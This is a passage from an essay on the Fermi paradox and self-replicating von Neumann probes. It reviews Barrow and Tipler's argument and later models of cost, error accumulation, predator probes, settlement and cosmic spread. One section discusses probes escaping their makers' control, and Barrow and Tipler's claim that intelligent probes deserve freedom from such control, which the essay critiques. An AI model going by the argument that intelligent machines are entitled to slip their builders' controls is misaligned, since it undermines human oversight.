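Other correspondents doubted that anyone would pay. Michael Gerver, of the Plasma Fusion Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, noted how hard it is to get $30 billion for research that might produce results in 10 or 20 years. He could easily believe that the chance of any species spending that much on results 10,000 years away was below 10⁻¹⁰. If so, every habitable planet in the Galaxy could have an intelligent species. Drake would support a probe only if it reported back in about a century, and he calculated that launching one that fast would take as much energy as the United States produced in 100 years. Tipler replied that Drake's estimate was too high by a factor of a hundred or more, because nuclear explosions could drive the rocket. He priced a slow thousand-tonne probe at $3 billion to $30 billion. This assumes that nearly all the cost is fuel, that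 the fuel costs no more than gasoline, and that the probe travels at only 30 kilometres per second, at which crossing the Galaxy would take about a billion years.

Barrow and Tipler first limit the question to species that want contact, whose motives we know by definition. They argue that such a species has better reasons to send probes than to broadcast. The sender of a probe doesn't have to guess which radio frequency the other side uses, and the probe could put a "Drink Coca-Cola" sign a thousand miles across into orbit around their planet. The physicist Philip Morrison had thought that a species might make one ceremonial voyage to neighbours it had already found by radio. Barrow and Tipler answer that a single probe could stop on the way and copy itself, adding less than 10 per cent to a journey of over 100 light-years. But their conclusion then applies only to species that want contact.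 As Gerver noted, a Galaxy full of species unwilling to pay for a probe, including ours, might contain none with a serious interest in contact.

John Daugman of Harvard had complained in Physics Today that Tipler's aliens were so human that they ought to drive Chevys. On page 593, Barrow and Tipler argue that the urge to spread isn't peculiar to humans, because every living thing on Earth has a phase in which it disperses into new territory, and natural selection works against groups that stay put. They therefore expect at least some groups in any intelligent species to spread as far as their technology allows. Colonies elsewhere would also let the species survive a nuclear war or the death of its star. They add on page 600 that even if survival didn't depend on colonization, some group would believe it did and launch the probes.

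That group would have to get past anyone who wanted to stop it. Barrow and Tipler accept that governments can control nuclear weapons today, because the weapons are expensive and the factories are hard to hide. But once people can build a dangerous machine cheaply in small hidden laboratories, they argue on page 599, some will have it even if it is illegal. They expect this to happen with nuclear weapons too, with individuals owning them within 500 years if prices keep falling. This weakens their case, because on their own figures a probe does not become as cheap as a home computer for 800 years, at least three centuries after individuals own nuclear weapons. A rich individual could afford a probe after 400 years, so probes could still come first, but by a century at most.

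Sagan and Newman also suggested that an advanced civilization might use its resources so efficiently that it didn't need anyone else's. Barrow and Tipler reply on page 600 that all activity is information processing, and that a solar system can support at most 10⁷⁰ bits of it. If science keeps growing at its current rate, they calculate, we will reach that limit in 5,000 years. Their figures imply growth of about 2 per cent a year, or a doubling roughly every 35 years. A second solar system would therefore last about 35 years, less than the time it takes to reach one. As von Hoerner also argued, colonization cannot sustain exponential growth.

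The resource argument also depends on a whole civilization growing for thousands of years. The replies about dispersal, beliefs about survival and falling costs require only that one group launch one successful probe, so they are much stronger. Hart's point that a single exception is enough applies to groups within a species as well as to whole species. Older neighbours cannot restrain the first species to arise, because it has no older neighbours, so its own government would have to do all the suppressing. But if building a probe takes the resources of a state, one willing group is not enough, and the replies work only if probes become cheap or some state decides to build them.

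### Whether a zoo could keep its secret

Perhaps the probes are here and hiding, an idea John Ball named the zoo hypothesis in 1973. Newman and Sagan connect it with the idea of a "Codex Galactica", an unbreakable rule against contacting or colonizing inhabited planets. They concede that nobody could prove such a rule exists, but think it would become testable if astronomers detected civilizations elsewhere.

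Barrow and Tipler cannot simply dismiss the idea, since on page 596 they recommend probes as a way to study another species without its knowledge. They suggest looking for waste heat from construction in the asteroid belt, and note with amusement that much of the infrared radiation astronomers detect does come from there. But they consider lasting secrecy impossible, because a reserve needs game wardens to enforce it and no police force prevents all crime. Some people in a civilization spread over many light-years would think it wrong to leave us in ignorance and disease, and the wardens could not stop them from beaming a radio signal at the Earth.

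One such dissident would be enough only if the signal arrived when someone could receive it. Humans have had radio for little more than a century, so nobody would have noticed a broadcast that reached Earth 10,000 years ago. Barrow and Tipler must therefore assume that dissidents transmit for a very long time, or that there are so many of them that someone is always transmitting. They must also assume that the wardens cannot silence a transmitter.

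Barrow and Tipler make another argument on page 598 that doesn't depend on dissidents. Probes that arrived a billion years ago would have found only single-celled organisms here, and so had no reason to hide. Even if a rule did protect the Solar System, colonists should have filled uninhabited systems elsewhere, and we might see the waste heat. This is a good objection to a zoo that covers the whole Galaxy, but a single launch would not produce that heat unless the probes' descendants kept building on a huge scale, around most stars, for a very long time.

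### Losing control of the probes

Barrow and Tipler take the danger of runaway probes seriously on page 595. No copying process is perfect, so a copy might lack the program that keeps it under its makers' control and "go into business for itself". One precaution they suggest is to build that program so deeply into the rest of the probe's programming that the probe cannot reproduce without it. They compare this to the constraints that genetic engineers impose on the cells they work with. This precaution should deal with a missing program, but it does less about an altered one and nothing about instructions that were wrong from the start, since accurate copying would spread those everywhere.

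They also suggest that the probes could found colonies of the species that built them and be less intelligent than the colonists, who could then destroy any that slipped out of control. But in the book's scheme the colonists start as egg cells that the probe synthesizes. Until they grow up, only the probe could keep itself under control, and a runaway could be on its way to the next star by then. Greater intelligence also doesn't guarantee success against something that breeds quickly, as the difficulty of getting rid of rats shows.

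Barrow and Tipler think the builders most likely would not mind. In their view, an advanced von Neumann probe would be an intelligent being "made of metal rather than flesh and blood". They observe that human rights have gradually spread to more people, and that arguments against treating intelligent computers as persons closely resemble nineteenth-century arguments against full rights for black people and women. If the trend continues, civilized species will accept the probes as fellow beings and heirs, with the same right to freedom as their makers. On page 600 they apply this to Sagan and Newman's proposal, arguing that restricting the use of such machines would mean restricting an ethnic group's right to live and reproduce. They ask whether an advanced civilization would engage in "such explicit racism".

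If the probes are persons, this is a serious objection to enslaving or destroying them, but a much weaker one to not building them, because a ban on construction takes nothing from anyone who already exists. Human rights also do not normally include a right to turn all available matter into one's descendants. The argument is hard to reconcile with the other two precautions, since a program that keeps a person obedient by threatening sterility limits that person's freedom. A free probe might also decide not to spread through the Galaxy.

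Wiley defends the probes similarly. He thinks their critics imagine a crude machine, whereas an advanced probe would be at least as thoughtful as a human and would notice if one of its offspring was dangerous. He argues that if we cannot imagine wise human explorers becoming a cancer on the Galaxy, we should not expect probes to become one. But intelligence does not determine what a being wants, and human colonies have often stopped serving their founders' purposes.

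Barrow and Tipler also give an economic reason not to fear machines more intelligent than their makers. They hold that all wealth is ultimately information, which such machines would greatly increase, and that both sides would gain from cooperation under the theory of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a robot can draw ten maps or prepare ten meals, while a human can draw one map or prepare five meals. The robot is faster at both, but a map takes the human as long as five meals and the robot only as long as one. If the human gives the robot two meals for a map, the human saves the time needed to make three meals, and the robot gets two meals in the time it would take to make one.

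The theorem compares trading with not trading when each side keeps what it already has. It doesn't guarantee that robots will trade when they could take what they want, or that the human will earn enough to live on. Robots that make better use of land and energy could outbid humans for both, and building another robot might cost less than feeding a human. The human may gain from each exchange and still be poorer than before the robots existed. Barrow and Tipler claim on page 596 that the makers would be wealthier with the robots than without them, but the theorem doesn't show this.

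Later on the same page, Barrow and Tipler themselves give a reason for doubt. They describe a species that destroys its rivals because it believes two species cannot occupy the same ecological niche in the same territory. They add that once intelligent species live in space colonies, their niches must overlap, because each can use all of a solar system's resources. The niches of robots and their makers would overlap too. Barrow and Tipler advise treating the robots well, since Frankenstein's monster was kind until people mistreated him.

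In Chapter 10, Barrow and Tipler expect the Universe to end in great heat or great cold, neither of which *Homo sapiens* could survive. Intelligent machines might survive either, and Barrow and Tipler suggest on page 615 that such machines could carry human values into an unlimited future. By this argument, a species has a reason to build them even if it has no interest in aliens, and a permanent ban would condemn its civilization to eventual extinction. But a probe that has lost part of its program and only multiplies might preserve nothing its makers cared about, so builders who want their values to survive have good reason to worry about losing control.

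In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (2022), Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, proposes a safeguard, a built-in limit on copying modelled on telomeres. Telomeres are caps on the ends of chromosomes that shorten each time a cell divides, until after about 50 divisions the cell stops dividing. A probe's computer memory would similarly degrade once it reached its copying limit. Ellery recalls in an editorial, *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022), that Barrow introduced him to the chapter when he was a student at Sussex, and that following up its sources turned him from a believer in ETI into a sceptic.

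The effect depends on what the counter counts. If it limits only how many offspring each machine has, the population can still grow without end, since two each is enough. If copies inherit the count, as cells do, the whole line stops after a fixed number of generations. The book's crossing takes 20,000 steps, and a limit of that many generations would give no protection. But *The prospect of von Neumann probes* also gives Ellery's estimate that probes could colonize the Galaxy in 24 generations, over about a million years, with at most 48 offspring each. They would have to travel about 4,000 light-years at a time to cross the whole Galaxy. An inherited limit of 24 generations could keep numbers down and still let probes reach every star, which would answer much of Sagan and Newman's objection if the counter worked. Ellery is not confident that it would, because cancer cells rebuild their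 telomeres and go on dividing, and he finds that counters in machines would be vulnerable to the same kind of runaway.

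## Tests of the argument since the book, 1988 to 2026

### Reviews, letters and Barrow's later view

Martin Gardner reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books on 8 May 1986 and called it "long, fascinating, exasperating". He treated Chapter 9 mainly as a step towards the book's last claim, that life can never die out once it has begun. He quoted Sagan and Newman's maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence against the argument about probes. The maxim alone does not answer Barrow and Tipler, who argue that the evidence ought to be here. Gardner also reported that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought Tipler had misread evolutionists who call our intelligence improbable. They mean that evolution would be unlikely to repeat the path it took on Earth, without ruling out other paths to intelligence.

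In December 1987 Tipler reviewed a conference volume on extraterrestrial life for Physics Today. He compared the field to parapsychology and asked whether it belonged in the International Astronomical Union. Replies appeared in September 1988. George Field, in *SETI* (1988), pointed out that physicists had also searched for gravitational waves without success (detectors found them in 2015), though he conceded that theory predicted those waves much more firmly than it predicted alien signals. Thomas McDonough of the Planetary Society wrote that astronomers had examined far less than 1 per cent of the most likely part of the radio search space. Jill Tarter of Berkeley added that NASA was still developing its equipment, and that Tipler was therefore interpreting results before anyone had collected the data.

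These are good answers to someone who infers from radio silence that we are alone. But Tipler relied mainly on the absence of visitors, which the letters barely addressed, as he complained in his reply. He also argued that nearly any motive for sending radio messages is a motive for travelling. In his view, a message spreads the sender's ideas as a colony spreads its genes, so anyone with moral objections to colonies should object to messages too. But colonists use material and space that somebody else might need, and messages don't, so a species could consistently send messages while refusing to send colonists.

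Two of the letters attacked an argument by the physicist Brandon Carter, which Tipler had used in his review and which the book covers in Chapter 8. Intelligence took about half the Sun's lifetime to evolve on Earth. Carter saw no reason for a biological timescale to be so close to an astronomical one, unless intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts and we are a rare exception. James Deardorff of Oregon State University thought it more natural to expect evolution times ranging from about 1 to 12 billion years. Tipler answered that many species would then have arisen billions of years ago, and asked what they had been doing since. This reply relies on his argument about probes, which Carter's argument does not need.

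Barrow, who had pointed Ellery to the chapter in the early 1990s, returned to the subject in a lecture at Gresham College in London on 20 February 2007. He described self-reproducing probes as a gloss that people put on Fermi's argument in the 1980s, and did not mention his own book. He suggested that we might see no probes because they are too small, because a wise civilization would not launch machines it could not control, or because too many fail. In the book, he and Tipler had rejected the second explanation and put the failure rate at one in ten thousand. Barrow suspected that the general lack of signalling civilizations is due to comets, asteroids, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, which set life back before it can protect itself. He still doubted that advanced species are common, but in this lecture he did not base that doubt on the absence of probes.

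### Putting the probes back into the models

When Wiley wrote *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, self-copying probes had almost vanished from models of how a civilization might spread. He complained that modellers left them out because of Sagan and Newman's 1983 paper, among others, and suspected that people who hoped for extraterrestrial intelligence preferred not to think about them. He is right that doubts about whether a species would want to launch probes are a poor reason to exclude them from a model, because a modeller can vary the fraction of species that do.

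Wiley did this with a product like the Drake equation, multiplying the number of societies that have ever existed, counting colonies, by the fraction that send probes, the number of missions each sends, and the fraction of the Galaxy each mission reaches. His lowest values were 100,000 societies, a tenth of them sending probes, one mission each, and 1 per cent of the Galaxy reached per mission, which gave 100 probes in the Solar System. His highest values gave 10¹¹. Wiley called the result absurd, as he intended it to be. But he took the number of societies from writers who already expected a well-populated Galaxy. If only ten societies have ever existed, his other low values give a hundredth of a probe, so the estimate has the same limit as Hart's argument.

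Wiley also argued against the fear of mutant probes. Exploring the Galaxy takes about 10¹¹ copies, one for each star, whereas a human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime. Even if probes were copied no more reliably than cells, he reasoned, the risk of a dangerous mutation over the whole project would be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer. Engineers should do much better, because a probe could check its program against a checksum, a number that changes if the program does, and refuse to start if they didn't match.

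This comparison counts all the copies together. How far errors accumulate depends on the number of copies made one after another in a single line, and the book's crossing needs 20,000 successive copies.

### Worn tools making worse tools

Axel Kowald, who worked on ageing at Newcastle University, proposed in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) that such errors stop every line of probes. He thought a probe might well mine Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt. NASA's Dawn spacecraft had recently visited Ceres and Vesta, the second largest, and found no sign of a probe.

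Kowald's model was the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. Ribosomes contain proteins, so ribosomes build the next ribosomes. If they make too many mistakes, each generation works less accurately, until the cell can no longer make usable proteins. Biologists call this an error catastrophe. Above a certain accuracy, however, the error rate levels off and the cell can go on indefinitely. Kowald argued that a probe faces the same problem, because its machine tools must cut, weld and assemble the next probe's machine tools. A checksum would not help, since the tools can deteriorate without any change to the program.

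Kowald illustrated this with what he called a toy model. After *n* generations, a probe works at a fraction *S* = *q*ⁿ of its original quality, and it needs a time

*T* = *k*/(*S* − 0.1)

to make a copy. When *S* falls to 0.1, copying stops. Kowald let each generation lose 5 per cent, so *q* is 0.95, and chose *k* to make the first copy take 500 years. With stars 5 light-years apart and probes travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light, the first 100 light-years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take 114,000. The probes never get past 225 light-years.

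The distance depends entirely on the 5 per cent figure. For the line to last 20,000 generations, each copying could lose only about one part in 9,000 of the quality. That is demanding, but the formula also assumes that quality always falls. Living things contradict this, since they have kept copying themselves for billions of years without a designer. Machinists have also long used rough tools to make more precise ones, by measuring parts against an outside standard. A probe could do the same with the wavelength of light and reject any part that failed.

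Kowald conceded that a lasting probe is possible but argued that nobody would want one, which makes the error catastrophe another argument about motive. He reasoned that stricter quality control takes time and equipment, so a sloppier probe copies itself faster, and that builders who live a few thousand years at most gain nothing from probes that still work after 200,000 years. This is a reasonable account of what most builders would choose, but to explain an empty Galaxy it must hold for all of them, including machines that don't age and builders who want their descendants to outlast their star.

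### Probes that eat probes

In 2005 Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that some mutant probes would prey on other probes, which would be a richer source of parts than asteroids. Wiley replied that predators could not catch an expanding front, because they too must stop to copy themselves. A wave of predators that starts later and moves at the same speed stays behind the prey until the prey have no more of the Galaxy to expand into.

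Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, asked what happens after that. He placed 500 stars in a ring around the Galaxy's centre, linked them to their neighbours, and gave each the equations that ecologists use for foxes and rabbits. Without the traffic between stars, these are

d*R*/d*t* = *aR*(1 − *R*/*K*) − *cRP*

d*P*/d*t* = *eRP* − *mP*

Here *R* is the number of prey and *P* the number of predators. Prey multiply at a rate *a* until they reach the limit *K* that local material can support, and predators eat them at a rate set by *c*. Predators multiply by eating prey, at a rate set by *e*, and break down at a rate *m*. The two populations rise and fall in turn, then usually settle, with the number of prey at *m*/*e*, just enough to keep the number of predators steady. With Forgan's standard values, a single star would end up with about 1,000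 prey and 430 predators, although it could support 20,000 prey.

When Forgan varied the growth rates, limits and movement between stars, the totals kept oscillating but large numbers of prey survived. He concluded that predation is "in effect not a solution at all". The figure of 1,000 is weak evidence, because he had to choose the rates, and predators that needed fewer prey would leave fewer alive. The more reliable finding is that predators with no other food starve before they eat all their prey, though a very small population could still die out by chance.

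There is also no obvious reason why predators should depend entirely on other probes for material. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, pointed out that a mutant would probably still be able to mine. When their model let predators use asteroids as well, the original probes died out and the predators multiplied about as fast as the originals would have. The makers' mission would fail, but machines would still fill the Galaxy. Predators could slow this growth only if they lost the ability to use anything but other probes. Chen and colleagues therefore advise designers to keep a probe's system for recognizing its own kind separate from its system for gathering material, so that one mutation is less likely to damage both.

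### Settlements that die out

Most earlier models also kept the stars still, but Jonathan Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues let them move in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2020). Nearby stars drift at about 30 kilometres per second, and the fastest at about 100. A settlement whose ships can travel only 10 light-years can wait until a suitable star comes within range, while its own star carries it across the Galaxy. Settlement then spreads across the Galaxy in at most about 300 million years, however slow the ships or rare the suitable worlds. This matches the book's figure for chemical rockets because the fastest stars move about as fast as those rockets.

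Settling the stars behind the front is also easy. Going from one settlement to 10¹¹ takes about 36 doublings, so settlements that doubled in number every 270 million years could have filled the Galaxy in ten billion years. This weakens the argument that gaps between suitable stars would stop the spread.

But the team then let settlements die. If a settlement lasts a time *T*ₛ on average, and takes a time *T*ₗ to found another when empty worlds are plentiful, the settled fraction of suitable systems levels off at

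*X* = 1 − *T*ₗ/*T*ₛ

Settlements that last a million years and need 800,000 years to found another would occupy 20 per cent of the suitable systems. In the simulations, settlements also survived in clusters where suitable stars lay close together. Neighbouring settlements kept resettling worlds where others had died out, while large regions around the clusters stayed empty. In one such run, a typical system had an 89 per cent chance of going a million years without a settlement. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues chose a million years as a minimum, and argued that traces of a brief settlement on Earth much longer ago would almost certainly have disappeared. So the Galaxy could hold many settlements now, and Earth could be in one of the empty regions.

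This is a strong reply to Hart, whose colonists were living creatures, but a weaker one to Tipler, whose probes were machines. The "Aurora effect", named after a novel by Kim Stanley Robinson, is that a habitable planet may still be unfit for settlers from elsewhere, whereas a probe needs only debris. In the model, if at least about 38 per cent of nearby stars are suitable, ships with a 10-light-year range can reach essentially every suitable system without waiting for stars to move. The share suitable for machines would probably be well above that.

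Dead machines would also leave longer-lasting remains, since an abandoned mine on an airless asteroid could outlast any city on Earth. If visits are independent, an 89 per cent chance of no visit in each million years falls to about one in 300 over 50 million years, and to practically zero over a billion. The gaps would have to last for billions of years while the stars mixed to explain a Solar System that machines have never touched, but they could be much shorter if nobody has yet noticed any remains.

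### How close anyone is to building one

All these models assume that the machine Jonathan Katz doubted in 1982 can be built. Ellery has done the most to answer him. In the abstract of his 2022 paper "Self-replicating probes are imminent", quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), he reports that his group has 3D-printed electric motors of a kind that a probe could perhaps make from material found in every star system. He also reports identifying a way to print neural-network circuits from similar materials, and concludes that universal constructors are feasible.

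*The prospect of von Neumann probes* describes the plan in more detail. Ellery replaces microchips, which need huge factories, with vacuum tubes. The mining and manufacturing robots would consist mostly of motors and these tubes. The system would have to recycle nearly everything, but it might still leave large clay deposits on asteroids, and astronomers could look for these deposits. The probe would build a large array of lasers and a lens to propel a light sail. Ellery expects the technology to be used first for industry on the Moon.

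This makes the machine more believable than it was in 1986, when Barrow and Tipler had little beyond forecasts. But a printed motor is only one part. The hard step is closure, in which the system makes every part it needs, including the printers, the refineries and the instruments that check the rest. Ellery forecasts that the machine is "imminent" but has not demonstrated it. One reader of Centauri Dreams objected that nobody knows whether a probe can survive the journey and keep making good copies, and that calling it sufficiently advanced does not show that it is possible.

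### From one galaxy to the Universe

In June 2026 David Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, extended the argument to other galaxies. Tipler had done the same in 1981 but never published a calculation that allowed for cosmic expansion, which slows travellers between galaxies. Jay Olson published one in 2015. Kipping's *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* reduces Olson's more elaborate model to three parameters: the rate λ at which a galaxy launches a wave of self-spreading technology, the speed *u* of the wave, and the time when launches can begin. Kipping calls the result an "infection" in the mathematical sense that a galaxy changes state permanently and from then on produces no observers like us.

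A galaxy escapes only if it launches no wave and no wave reaches it. A wave that set out at time *t*′ has by now covered a volume

*V*(*t*′) = (4π/3) [∫ *u* d*t*/*a*(*t*)]³

where the integral runs from *t*′ to the present and *a* is the size of the Universe relative to today. Dividing by *a* converts the distance covered at each moment into today's distances. If there are *n* galaxies per unit volume and launches began a time *T* ago, the filled fraction is

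*f* = 1 − exp[−λ*T* − λ*n* ∫ *V*(*t*′) d*t*′]

The first term in the exponent is the expected number of launches from the galaxy itself. The second is the expected number of launches elsewhere that were early and close enough to reach it.

To set the starting time, Kipping assumed that a planet needs about 4.5 billion years, the Earth's age, to produce a technological species. His cautious case adds 2.8 billion years for planets to form, because the star Kepler-444 has small planets about 11 billion years old. His preferred case adds nothing, because he argued that older planets or faster evolution probably exist somewhere.

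| Speed | First launches after the Big Bang | Launches that half fill the Universe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1*c* | 7.3 billion years | 1 per 240,000 galaxies |
| 0.1*c* | 4.5 billion years | 1 per million galaxies |
| Nearly *c* | 4.5 billion years | 1 per billion galaxies |

One launch per million galaxies is about one per 10¹⁷ stars. So few launches could fill half the Universe because each wave grows so large. At a tenth of the speed of light, a wave that started 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang would now extend about 1.4 billion light-years and contain some three million galaxies. Ten times as many launches would fill 99.9 per cent of the Universe, so only a narrow range of launch rates would leave it about half filled.

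But each wave must cross the space between galaxies and keep going for billions of years. Galaxies are typically millions of light-years apart, so a single flight at 0.1*c* takes tens of millions of years, compared with about 17,000 years for the book's slow probes. Kipping's waves also never die out. The enormous odds therefore apply to a launch that succeeds on this scale, not to every civilization that builds a probe.

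Kipping then raised a difficulty for his own argument. If filled regions produce no observers, everyone who asks the question lives in an unfilled one, and in an infinite universe some of these gaps remain even when 99.9 per cent is full. Under what philosophers call the self-sampling assumption, we reason as though each of us were a random pick from all the observers who actually exist. We should then expect to find ourselves in a gap whether the Universe is almost empty of machines or almost full of them, so we can learn very little from our existence alone about which is true.

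A rival rule, the self-indication assumption, favours theories on which more observers exist. Kipping supposed that species like ours arise in proportion to λ, but only in the unfilled fraction of the Universe, so their number is proportional to λ(1 − *f*). That number is small if λ is very low, because few species arise, or very high, because little room is left for them. It peaks when *f* is about 63 per cent, so this rule suggests that launches do happen and that the Universe is now well over half full. The result depends heavily on the assumed link between λ and species like ours, and Kipping acknowledges that nobody has a definitive theory of this kind of reasoning. He also writes that λ must be tiny, around 10⁻²⁰ per star per billion years, to be compatible with our existence, which is hard to reconcile with his point that observers would find themselves in gaps at any value of λ.

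The selection effect applies only if the machines prevent observers from evolving. Barrow and Tipler's standard probe need not do so in the system it studies. If such probes had filled the Galaxy, we could exist among them, so finding none would be evidence that they have not. Our own survival is much weaker evidence against machines that take whole systems apart, because nobody could have observed the alternative. Telescope observations could provide better evidence if galaxies filled with machines look different from empty ones. Astronomers would then see a wave of machines spreading at 0.1*c* long before it arrived, but a wave moving at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon after its light did.
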